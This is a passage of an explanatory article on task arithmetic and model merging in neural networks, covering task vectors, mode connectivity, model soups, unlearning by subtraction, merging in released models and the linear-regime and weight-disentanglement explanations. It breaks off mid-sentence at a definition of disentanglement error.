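# Task arithmetic and model merging: predicting weight edits without mechanistic understanding

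## What are task vectors and model merging, and what counts as predicting an edit?

Task arithmetic changes what a trained neural network does by adding to or subtracting from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An engineer trains a copy of a model further on, say, legal contracts, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is called a task vector. Adding it to the original model gives that model the skill with contracts. Subtracting it should make the model worse at them, and adding several task vectors should give one model several skills. Model merging more broadly combines the weights of several trained models into one model of the same size, without further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call it a mainstream component of language-model development.

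The people who make these edits seldom know which parts of the network carry which skill. They have the weights and know what data each model was trained on, which is often enough to predict roughly what an edit will do. How much they can predict, and whether understanding the network's internals would help them predict more, depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

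A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many multiplications and additions, and most of its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training begins with pretraining, in which a program runs the network on a very large general collection of text or images and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. The result is the base model. Its weights, listed in a fixed order, can be pictured as a point, θ_0, in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning continues the training from θ_0 on a smaller dataset chosen for one purpose, and ends at a nearby point, θ_ft.

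Ordinary fine-tuning can move every weight, so each new purpose costs another copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way. They leave a weight matrix W_0 of the base model frozen and train only an addition to it, which they store as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W_0 + BA

W_0 is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d and k. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so a full update to a square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while B and A with r = 2 have about 49,000 in total. In one GPT-3 setup, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such an add-on is called an adapter. Hu and colleagues point out that one can switch a running model to another task by subtracting BA and adding a different product B′A′, which is already arithmetic on weight differences.

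### The task vector and the edit

The name "task vector" comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_0

To edit the base model, one multiplies the task vector by a coefficient λ and adds it:

θ_new = θ_0 + λτ

Setting λ = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0 gives the base model. A value between 0 and 1 moves the weights part of the way from the base to the fine-tuned model, and a negative value moves them from the base in the opposite direction. To combine tasks, one adds their vectors and multiplies the sum by λ.

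A made-up network with three weights is enough to show all of it.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model θ_0 | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tuned on task A | 0.70 | −1.20 | 1.90 |
| Fine-tuned on task B | 0.40 | −0.90 | 1.90 |
| τ_A | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| τ_B | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| θ_0 + 0.5 τ_A | 0.60 | −1.20 | 1.95 |
| θ_0 − τ_A | 0.30 | −1.20 | 2.10 |
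| θ_0 + τ_A + τ_B | 0.60 | −0.90 | 1.80 |
| θ_0 + 0.5 (τ_A + τ_B) | 0.55 | −1.05 | 1.90 |

The last row is also the average of the two fine-tuned models, so averaging is a special case of task arithmetic (for n models, λ = 1/n). The two tasks change the first weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel, which is one way merged tasks can interfere with each other. No training run passed through the weights in the last three rows, so whether a real network still works with such weights is an empirical question.

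Task arithmetic requires models with the same architecture, so that their weights correspond one to one, and Ilharco and colleagues used only models fine-tuned from the same base. Many models still qualify. When they wrote, the Hugging Face Hub, a website where people share models, held more than 3,000 models fine-tuned from a single version of the language model BERT.

The term "task vector" has a second meaning. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) study how a language model that reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can answer "Yellow" without any change to its weights. They found that a single vector of activations (the intermediate values a network computes while it processes an input) carries most of the rule that the examples imply. When they inserted this vector into a run without examples, the model kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy it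 had with them. From here on, "task vector" means a difference of weights.

### Why averaging weights can work at all

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights can easily produce a bad network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when this happens. They trained two copies of an image classifier on the same pictures in different random orders, then tested thirty evenly spaced mixtures αW_1 + (1 − α)W_2 of the final weights. The barrier is the highest error along the line between the two sets of weights minus the average error at the two ends. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is near zero (Frankle and colleagues allowed up to two percentage points).

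When the copies trained separately from the very start, error along the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. This rise disappeared if the copies separated a little later. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, a small image network, while ResNet-50, a larger one, needed about 20%.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share all of its pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned one pretrained image network twice on the same new task and found no barrier between the two resulting networks. Networks trained on that task from random weights had a barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pair was also closer together, with a distance of 193 on one set of photographs, compared with 815 for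 the pair trained from scratch.

Distance matters because of a standard inequality, which Song and Zheng reproduce. If the slope of the loss cannot change faster than some constant K as the weights move, then

loss(average of θ_1 and θ_2) − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖²

If K is the same for both pairs, the distances from Neyshabur and colleagues make the upper bound about eighteen times lower for the fine-tuned pair. However, the actual value may be lower than the bound, and the engineer is not given K.

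Another reason is that two networks trained separately may hold the same skill in different places, because reordering a layer's neurons, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Averaging the two networks then mixes unrelated neurons. A shared base fixes the order in advance. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), raw averages of separately pretrained language models score close to chance on standard tests. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two usual routes to linear connectivity, which are sharing an early stretch of training and aligning the two models' internal order. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used alignment to join separately trained language models of a billion parameters with only small barriers.

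Engineers soon used the connectivity of fine-tuned models. They had usually fine-tuned a model many times with different settings, kept the best result and discarded the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the models' weights instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The best single model got 80.38% right, and a uniform soup, the average of all 72, got 79.97%. A greedy soup got 81.03%. It starts from the best model, tries the others from most to least accurate, and keeps each one only if the average does no worse on images held back from training. Both soups take the same compute to run as a single fine-tuned model.

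A common base does not guarantee any of this. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT text classifiers that had the same base and training data and differed only in random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the last layer. Some pairs had large barriers between them. The models fell into clusters that matched different ways of solving the task. On one dataset, models in one cluster largely ignored word order, while those in the other relied on sentence structure. Their scores on ordinary test data were similar, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

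### Knowing the mechanism and knowing only the difference

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, a correct prediction shows mechanistic understanding only if it comes from knowing which internal components produce the behaviour, and how.

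*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives about as clear an example as exists. The researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside this circuit at its average value, but it largely could not when they froze only the circuit this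 way.

Researchers can use such knowledge to make forecasts. A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Even on simple tasks, the work takes a researcher roughly a day per circuit, in models that need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary ones with the same ability.

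By contrast, someone with a task vector made from Python code knows only what the training data was and how much each weight changed. They can calculate the vector's length or its angle to another task vector. These figures may be useful for prediction, but they describe only the weight difference. A small angle means that two fine-tunings moved the weights in similar directions, but it doesn't show which neurons, if any, respond to quotation marks.

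### Four things to predict

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector to make the model's writing less toxic. One could try to forecast several things about the edited model before running it.

The easiest prediction is the direction of the change, such as whether the share of toxic text will rise or fall. A random guess is right half the time, and the way the engineer made the vector already suggests the answer. Even a correct prediction can mislead, because a model so damaged that it writes gibberish also produces no toxic text. A random vector of the same length is a useful comparison because it shows the effect of merely disturbing the weights.

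One might also want to know which of several candidate edits will do best. This requires ranking the edits, but not predicting their scores. For example, an engineer might have fifty fine-tuned models to choose from but can test only three merges.

Forecasting the size of the effect is harder. It means predicting that the share of toxic outputs will drop from 5% to 1%, rather than to 4%. Accurate sizes for every candidate would also give the direction and the ranking, but a method can rank fifty merges correctly and still be far off on the size of every effect.

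An edit can also have side effects, which are changes in abilities it should leave alone. Researchers check for these with control tasks. Ilharco and colleagues measured how well the model still predicted ordinary Wikipedia text after the toxicity edit, and they used ImageNet for edits to image classifiers. Control tasks can't cover everything a language model can do, so a prediction of "no side effects" is always partly a prediction about tests that nobody has run.

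### Prediction and validation search

A forecast of any of these kinds has to be made before anyone tests the merge. Much published work instead chooses edits by testing them. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient λ using validation sets of examples held out of training. They made the edit with a range of coefficients, ran each version on those examples and kept the best. This is measurement, and it would work equally well for someone with no expectation about which coefficient would perform best. The greedy soup recipe also tests each average before accepting it.

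A validation score estimates how a merged model will do on new examples of the same kind. It is based on a sample of that finished model's behaviour, so it does not help predict the results of a merge that nobody has made yet. Many results in this field combine prediction with this kind of measurement. The researchers predicted the direction but searched for the coefficient, so the size of the reported effect depends partly on the search.

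*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a search over weightings can add to a merge. The researchers worked with four 70-billion-parameter language models, all built on Llama 3 and specialised in calling software tools. The models scored between 54.49% and 78.56% on a public test of that skill. An equal average of the four scored 68.33%, ten points below the best of them and about one point above their mean. The researchers then picked three of the models by their scores on different parts of the test and tried weightings in steps of 0.1, which gives 36 combinations. The best, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reached 80.68%. As they acknowledge, they chose both the models and the weights using the same test scores they reported, because the test has no separate validation portion. Part of the gain over the best single model may therefore be a fit to that particular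 test. They also checked for damage on unrelated tests and found no significant loss. Because they found the best weighting by building and scoring merges, the result doesn't predict which weighting would be best for three other models.

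## What happens when task vectors are added, subtracted or combined by analogy?

Ilharco and colleagues tried three operations on task vectors: subtracting one, adding several, and combining three to approximate a fourth that they had not trained. Most of their experiments used CLIP, the image model from the soup experiments, in three sizes, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and classifying satellite photographs.

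### Subtraction

Setting θ_new = θ_0 − λτ for each task reduced ViT-L/14's average accuracy on the task to be forgotten from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

The loss in ImageNet accuracy was small partly because λ was chosen to limit it. The chosen value was the largest, among those from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, that preserved at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. The main finding is how much of the target skill was lost within that limit.

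| Version of the model | CLIP ViT-L/14, target tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | GPT-2 Large, toxic outputs | GPT-2 Large, perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target data | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10^10 |

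The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. It lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by as much as the task vector did, but lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points. The direction of the task vector therefore matters, since not every change of that size destroys a narrow skill before it hurts a general one.

Gradient ascent trains on the target data with the goal reversed, so every step makes the model worse at the task. It lowered target accuracy further than subtraction did but also ruined the model, so a low target score is not enough by itself. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers scaled the task vector to protect ImageNet accuracy but applied the gradient-ascent change at full strength. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues moved only part of the way from the base model towards the gradient-ascent model and got a better trade-off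 than by subtracting the task vector. The table therefore supports the claim that subtraction is selective, but not that it is the best way to make a model forget.

Accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on others. It fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on scene recognition. A model that had literally forgotten how to tell ten digits apart would still be right about 10% of the time, so one that scores 2.7% must retain some information about the digits and give the wrong label anyway.

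Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a task vector tended to remove more accuracy where fine-tuning had added more. They point out that subtraction therefore works worst on behaviour the model already shows strongly. They had suspected that forgetting was weaker on scenes and cars because those pictures resemble ImageNet's, but removing the overlapping classes from the control task changed little.

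In the toxicity experiment, the researchers took the task vector made from toxic comments, subtracted it from GPT-2 Large, and generated 1,000 pieces of text with the edited model. The share that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. This was the largest rise the researchers allowed, since they had picked the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the base model's.

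Here the random vector changed neither figure. Gradient ascent removed all the toxic text by destroying the model's ability to write. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2, so subtraction did better on both measures. The benefit was much smaller in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, subtraction lowered the toxic share from 3.7% to 2.5%, and a random vector lowered it to 3.2%. The difference between the two methods is seven texts in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

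### Addition

Ilharco and colleagues compared merged models across tasks of different difficulty using normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. Each fine-tuned model therefore scores 100% on its own task. Merged models made by adding pairs of CLIP task vectors averaged 98.9%. With all eight task vectors available, the best merged model averaged 91.2% over the eight tasks.

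Before any editing, ViT-L/14 has a normalised accuracy of about 69% on these tasks, because CLIP can already do all of them to some extent. One model trained on the data from all eight tasks reached 99.4%. Adding eight vectors therefore scores about eight points lower than joint training, but it doesn't require having all the data in one place, and a ninth task can be added without training the other eight again. The researchers also tried every subset of the eight vectors, and the best model they could build from a given set often left some of them out. They speculate that the vectors combine so well because they are nearly at right angles to one another.

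The researchers had fine-tuned all of the CLIP models themselves, with the same settings. A harder test used six models that other people had published on the Hugging Face Hub, all fine-tuned from Google's T5-base language model. The tasks were more varied, including judging film reviews, answering questions and summarising news. Merged pairs still averaged 96.7% of the single-task models' scores. Results varied more between pairs than they had for CLIP, and some pairs outperformed the single-task models.

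Adding a vector from someone else's task can also slightly improve a model on its own task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on four text-classification tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and found 427 compatible models on the Hub. They tried adding each one's task vector to their own models and used held-out data to choose the best vector and coefficient. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on individual tasks, but they had no way to tell beforehand which vector would help.

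### Analogy

The third operation is for a task without suitable training data. Suppose A is to B as C is to D, and there are task vectors for A, B and C but not for D. Ilharco and colleagues estimate the missing one as

τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A)

In one experiment, task D was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews. The available data were labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites. Fine-tuning T5 to classify Amazon reviews gave τ_C. Fine-tuning two more copies to continue text gave τ_A for Amazon reviews and τ_B for Yelp reviews. The hope is that τ_C contains a part for judging sentiment and a part for the way people write on Amazon. If so, adding τ_B − τ_A to τ_C should replace the Amazon part with the Yelp part.

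With T5-small, the model trained on Amazon labels classified 88.6% of Yelp reviews correctly, the model built by analogy 89.9%, and a model trained on Yelp labels 91.1%, so the analogy closed about half of the gap. With T5-large, the three figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%, so there was little gap to close. When Amazon was the target instead, the analogy improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

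The analogy did better in all six comparisons, but the search for its coefficients made that likely. The researchers gave the sentiment vector one coefficient and the other two vectors a shared one, and tried every combination from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One combination sets the sentiment vector's coefficient to 1 and the shared one to 0, which gives the model trained on Amazon labels. The chosen analogy therefore could not do worse than the model it was compared with on the data used for the search.

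A second experiment used pictures. The researchers took 125 kinds of object that appear in both ImageNet photographs and a collection of human sketches, and split them into two halves. That gave four groups, which they explain with dogs and lions: photographs of dogs, photographs of lions, sketches of dogs and sketches of lions. To improve CLIP on sketches of lions without using any, they computed

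τ(sketched lion) ≈ τ(sketched dog) + τ(photographed lion) − τ(photographed dog)

Averaged over the four groups and the three sizes of CLIP, accuracy rose by 3.4 points, about as much as from training on a hundred or so labelled examples of the missing group. The gain was about 6.3 points for sketches and 0.5 for photographs, where CLIP had less room to improve because it already recognised 86 to 96% of them. These gains were measured against the unedited model. Training on sketched dogs might well help with sketched lions by itself, so without a test of the sketched-dog vector alone, one can't tell how much the difference between the two photograph vectors contributed.

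The most striking results come from the weakest test. Ilharco and colleagues collected pictures of kings, queens, men and women, and built a vector for each category from the other three. ViT-L/14 went from recognising none of the pictures to recognising all of the kings, queens and women and 96% of the men. But CLIP's pretraining data already included many kings and queens, so the researchers labelled every category "something" to simulate a new concept. The model only had to choose between "something" and the thousand ImageNet classes, so it could have scored perfectly by calling every portrait "something", even if it couldn't tell a king from a queen.

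### Which of these outcomes could one have predicted?

Someone who knew only what data each vector came from could have predicted the direction of nearly all these changes. Subtracting a vector lowered accuracy on all eight tasks in ViT-L/14, and the comparison with random vectors shows that damage to the model doesn't fully explain the drop. The outcomes are also fairly repeatable. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP five times on each of two tasks, changing only the random seed, all 25 possible merges gave similar accuracy.

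The link between what fine-tuning adds and what subtraction removes might offer a way to rank edits, since an engineer could measure what fine-tuning adds before attempting the subtraction. However, the researchers noticed this pattern in results they already had and did not use it to predict new ones.

The researchers could not predict how much to scale each vector, so they had to search for each coefficient on validation data. For addition, the best coefficient varied greatly between combinations. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but they still recommend tuning. A longer search also improved results in the sketch experiment, where giving each of the three vectors its own coefficient added another 0.7 points but took a thousand evaluations instead of ten.

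The researchers set a limit on side effects rather than predicting them. They decided how far ImageNet accuracy could fall or perplexity could rise, and kept their edits within that limit.

### Can subtraction make a language model unlearn?

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Task Vector Bases* that researchers have since used subtraction against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination. These are broad tendencies. Unlearning usually has the stricter goal of removing the influence of particular training data, such as one person's records or a copyrighted book, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. The ideal comparison is a model retrained without the data.

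Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, made that comparison for eight unlearning methods. They fine-tuned one seven-billion-parameter language model on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books and related material. To remove the books, for example, they trained the second model further on them until it overfitted, then subtracted the resulting change in weights with a coefficient of 1. They tested memory by giving the model the start of a passage and scoring how closely its continuation matched the real text, where 100 is a perfect match.

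Subtracting the task vector barely reduced memorisation. The memory score for the books fell from 99.8 to 99.7, while a model that had never seen them scored 14.3. For the news it fell from 58.4 to 57.2, against 20.8 for the retrained model, and the model became slightly better at answering questions about the articles it was supposed to forget. A statistical test for whether a text had been in the training data worked exactly as well as before. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues call task vectors "especially effective" at removing memorised text, but their measurements contradict this. Gradient ascent removed too much, as it had with CLIP. The memory score fell to zero, but so did the score on the material the model should have kept.

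One possible reason is that subtraction works less well on strong behaviour, as Ilharco and colleagues had found. A model that can recite a book almost perfectly has little more to learn from it, so further training may produce a short or uninformative task vector. The fixed coefficient could also have been too small. The news model lost nothing on the articles it was meant to keep, which suggests that more could have been subtracted.

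Strong memory can't be the whole explanation, because subtraction has worked on facts that a model had learned just as well. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used questions and answers about fictional authors that a small language model, Phi-1.5, had learned. They removed the authors in groups of four to simulate successive deletion requests. Plain subtraction cut the score for the first group from 0.96 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match with the right answer and the researchers treat about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting. The model's score on everything else fell only from 0.52 to 0.48.

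Four requests later the score was down to 0.30, a loss of over two fifths of the model's usefulness on this measure. Testing only the first deletion would have given no warning of this. Part of the damage accumulates with each subtraction. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also argue that each deletion makes the model partly forget similar data that it has not yet been told to remove, so removing that data later at full strength removes too much. Their method still subtracts task vectors, but trains each one mainly on a different subset of the weights and makes weaker changes where the model has already begun to forget. It kept the score at 0.45 after five requests.

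This spread to similar material is somewhat predictable. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) made a task vector from one set of Harry Potter text and subtracted it from Phi-3-small, a seven-billion-parameter model. The model's score on that text fell by 56%. Its score fell by 42 or 52% on a second Harry Potter set (the published scores and percentage disagree) and by 21% on less closely related text. An engineer who knows which datasets resemble each other could guess the order of these losses, but even the smallest is too large to ignore.

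Subtraction on request also takes a lot of storage, because the engineer must keep the vector for anything they may later want to remove, and each vector is as large as the model. Loading 72 fine-tuned copies of even the smallest CLIP model in these experiments can take more than 200 gigabytes of memory, according to Zeng and colleagues. They reduce this by storing a smaller number of mixtures, from which they can approximately reconstruct each vector.

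### Merging in released models

Addition has had more success outside research papers. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, used merging to build its 111-billion-parameter model of the same name. Separate teams started from one model that could already follow instructions and trained expert models in areas such as code, mathematics, safety and languages. Cohere merged these experts, trained a second round of experts from the result using examples of better and worse answers, and merged those too. It used merging mainly because each team could choose its own data and training settings, and the company could rebalance the final model without retraining it.

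The merge was a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1, which Cohere's engineers chose by manual search. They also tried more complicated methods, including task vectors with free coefficients, but found no significant improvement. Increasing an expert's weight usually improved the model in that expert's area, as expected, but the losses elsewhere were "much less predictable" and were found only by testing. This is broadly consistent with the original experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, though Cohere's model was far larger than any they used.

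Making a new merge took little time, but testing it on all of the roughly 500 measures the company tracked took longer. The engineers also made merges that left out one expert at a time, to find experts that were harming the others. Some of these clashes came from small differences in style or formatting between the teams' data. To reduce them, the engineers gave every expert a little data from other areas, and they concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than having the best possible expert in each area. On most mathematics and reasoning tests, the merged model scored within a few percentage points of the reasoning expert. The engineers then trained it further to repair flaws from the merge and to bring its answers closer to what people prefer.

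*Command A* describes other uses for merging. Averaging the models from two or three training runs that differed only in random seed gave the code team a better starting point for further training. For the multilingual expert, averaging across seeds helped slightly at the first stage of training and not at all at the second. Averaging an expert with the model it started from recovered abilities the expert had lost, especially in handling long documents.

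Engineers can also average checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during a single training run, to smooth out noise. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested this near the end of training, and an average of 13 late checkpoints ranked best overall among its merges. The team still kept an unmerged checkpoint as its main base model and published the merges only for comparison.

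Several 2026 reports describe merging experts made by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) covers a model that a company built to run on its own machines. The developers trained three experts from the same starting model, but long training in a single area made each one worse at general tasks, so none was fit to use alone. They combined the experts with SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, and set separate coefficients for different groups of weights within each layer. Unlike Cohere, they found that a short round of training after the merge made the model slightly worse at following instructions and calling software functions.

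*Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a robot model. The developers merged most of the experts with TIES, which resolves sign conflicts between task vectors. One model had a different training history, and its task vector looked so unlike the others that they added it in a separate step. On their main set of robotics tests, the merged model scored 58.5, compared with 60.1 for the robotics expert and 7.0 for the starting model.

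Such merges seem to match joint training only in some cases. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two experts, merges of the two, and one model trained on both kinds of task, using a test in which models operate simulated apps. All these models beat the base model, and they did not differ significantly from one another. This fits the small losses that Ilharco and colleagues found for pairs, though the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

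The main alternative to merging is distillation, in which a single student model learns to imitate each expert in that expert's area. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) finds that merging needs almost no additional compute once the experts exist, while distillation uses the most compute overall and the teachers' ability limits the student's. It still recommends distillation when preserving each expert's gains matters most. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports that leading developers often train separate experts before combining them, but that merging often gives worse results than other methods could. The developers of MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, combined their experts through distillation instead.

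## Why does adding weight differences so often work?

A neural network multiplies by its weights in one layer after another, so two changes that each work alone can disturb each other when combined. A network with two weights is enough to show how. Let

f(x) = a · b · x, with a = b = 1

The base model's output is then x. Suppose fine-tuning on task A changes a to 1 + δ, and fine-tuning on task B changes b to 1 + ε. Adding both task vectors gives

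(1 + δ)(1 + ε)x = x + δx + εx + δεx

The terms δx and εx are the separate effects of the two task vectors. The last term, δεx, is a cross-term that appears only when both changes are present. If both changes are 0.1, the separate effects sum to 0.2x and the cross-term is 0.01x, or 5% of that sum. If both changes are 1, the cross-term is 50% of the sum. The cross-term is also a reason to use a coefficient below 1, since halving both changes halves the separate effects but quarters the cross-term.

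Even a small change can interfere with another task. Task B's change adds εx to the output on every input, including task A's inputs, where the engineer wanted no change. A good merge therefore requires the separate effects to add up and each effect to occur only on its own task's inputs.

### The linear-regime hypothesis

Over a short enough distance, any smooth function is close to a straight line. For a network this means

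f(x; θ_0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_0)

which is called the first-order Taylor expansion. The gradient ∇f(x; θ_0) lists how fast the output on input x changes as each weight moves away from the base model. The dot means multiplying each weight's change by its entry in the gradient and summing the results. If the expansion were exact, there would be no cross-terms, because (τ_A + τ_B) · ∇f is just τ_A · ∇f + τ_B · ∇f. Fine-tuning is in the linear regime if it moves the weights so little that the expansion still describes the network well.

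Several papers, including those by Ilharco and colleagues on task arithmetic and Wortsman and colleagues on model soups, had suggested that this is why arithmetic on weights works. The idea was plausible, since fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. There was also a theoretical reason. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, the expansion becomes exact and remains so throughout training. In that limit, training depends on the neural tangent kernel,

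k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x′; θ_0)

which measures how strongly a small training step on the input x′ changes the output on x.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning three sizes of CLIP on the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used. They then put each task vector into the straight-line formula and used the formula in place of the network. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the formula and the network would have been about equally accurate, but the formula was much less accurate on single tasks at all three sizes.

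This result alone doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because the curved part of the network might help it learn a task but play no role in combining tasks. The researchers therefore also added and subtracted task vectors within the linearised model, finding the best coefficient for each version separately. They also tried training the linearised model from the start. The results for ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three models, were as follows.

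| Version of ViT-B/32 | Accuracy after adding eight vectors | Normalised accuracy | Target accuracy after subtracting one vector | ImageNet accuracy after subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 48.4% | – | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Linearised after fine-tuning | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Fine-tuned in linearised form | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 60.8% |

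Linearising after fine-tuning lowered the merged model's accuracy by 14 points, and by about 10 for the largest model, ViT-L/14. The straight-line approximation therefore doesn't account for task arithmetic as people practise it. Ordinary merged models get much of their accuracy from nonlinear effects of the weight changes, which the approximation leaves out.

Linearity may still make task vectors easier to combine. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point to the rise in normalised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.9%. This is weak evidence, because linearising had already made the single-task models worse, so the merged model was measured against a lower standard. Dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that the single-task models averaged about 93% before linearising and 70% after it. By that estimate, ordinary merging kept about half of what fine-tuning had added to the base model's 48.4%,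 while merging in the linearised model kept only about two fifths of a smaller gain.

The evidence from subtraction is better because it doesn't depend on this division. Subtraction reduced accuracy on the target task more in the linearised model, while ImageNet accuracy fell by almost the same amount. The best evidence comes from training in linearised form, which restored most of the lost single-task accuracy and produced a merged model that beat the ordinary one by 5.1 points. By the same rough estimate, this merged model kept about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning.

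The advantage of linearised models was smaller in ViT-L/14, at 3.4 points. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that larger models are already closer to the linear regime, because each weight needs to change less when there are more weights. Linearised models take two or three times as long to run and need about twice as much memory to train.

### Weight disentanglement

If linearity is not the explanation, it helps to state exactly what successful task arithmetic requires. Let D_i be the set of inputs that belong to task i, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call a model weight disentangled for a set of task vectors if

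f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_0 + α_iτ_i) when x is in D_i

f(x; θ_0 + α_1τ_1 + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_0) when x is in none of the sets

The merged model must behave as if the engineer had added only the car vector when its input is a picture of a car, and like the base model when the picture belongs to no task.

A network can be disentangled without being linear. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, x_1 and x_2, where x_2 = 0 for every car and x_1 = 0 for every handwritten digit. Fine-tuning on cars changes only the weight a, and fine-tuning on digits changes only b. Four small networks show the possible combinations of these two properties.

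| Network | Linear in its weights? | Weight disentangled? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a·x_1 + b·x_2 | Yes | Yes |
| a²·x_1 + b³·x_2 | No | Yes |
| (a + b)(x_1 + x_2) | Yes | No |
| a·b·(x_1 + x_2) | No | No |

The third network has no cross-term, but learning digits changes its output on cars. The second network is curved in both weights, yet merging works perfectly because each weight affects only one kind of picture.

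Real networks are at best approximately disentangled. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the shortfall for two tasks with the disentanglement error

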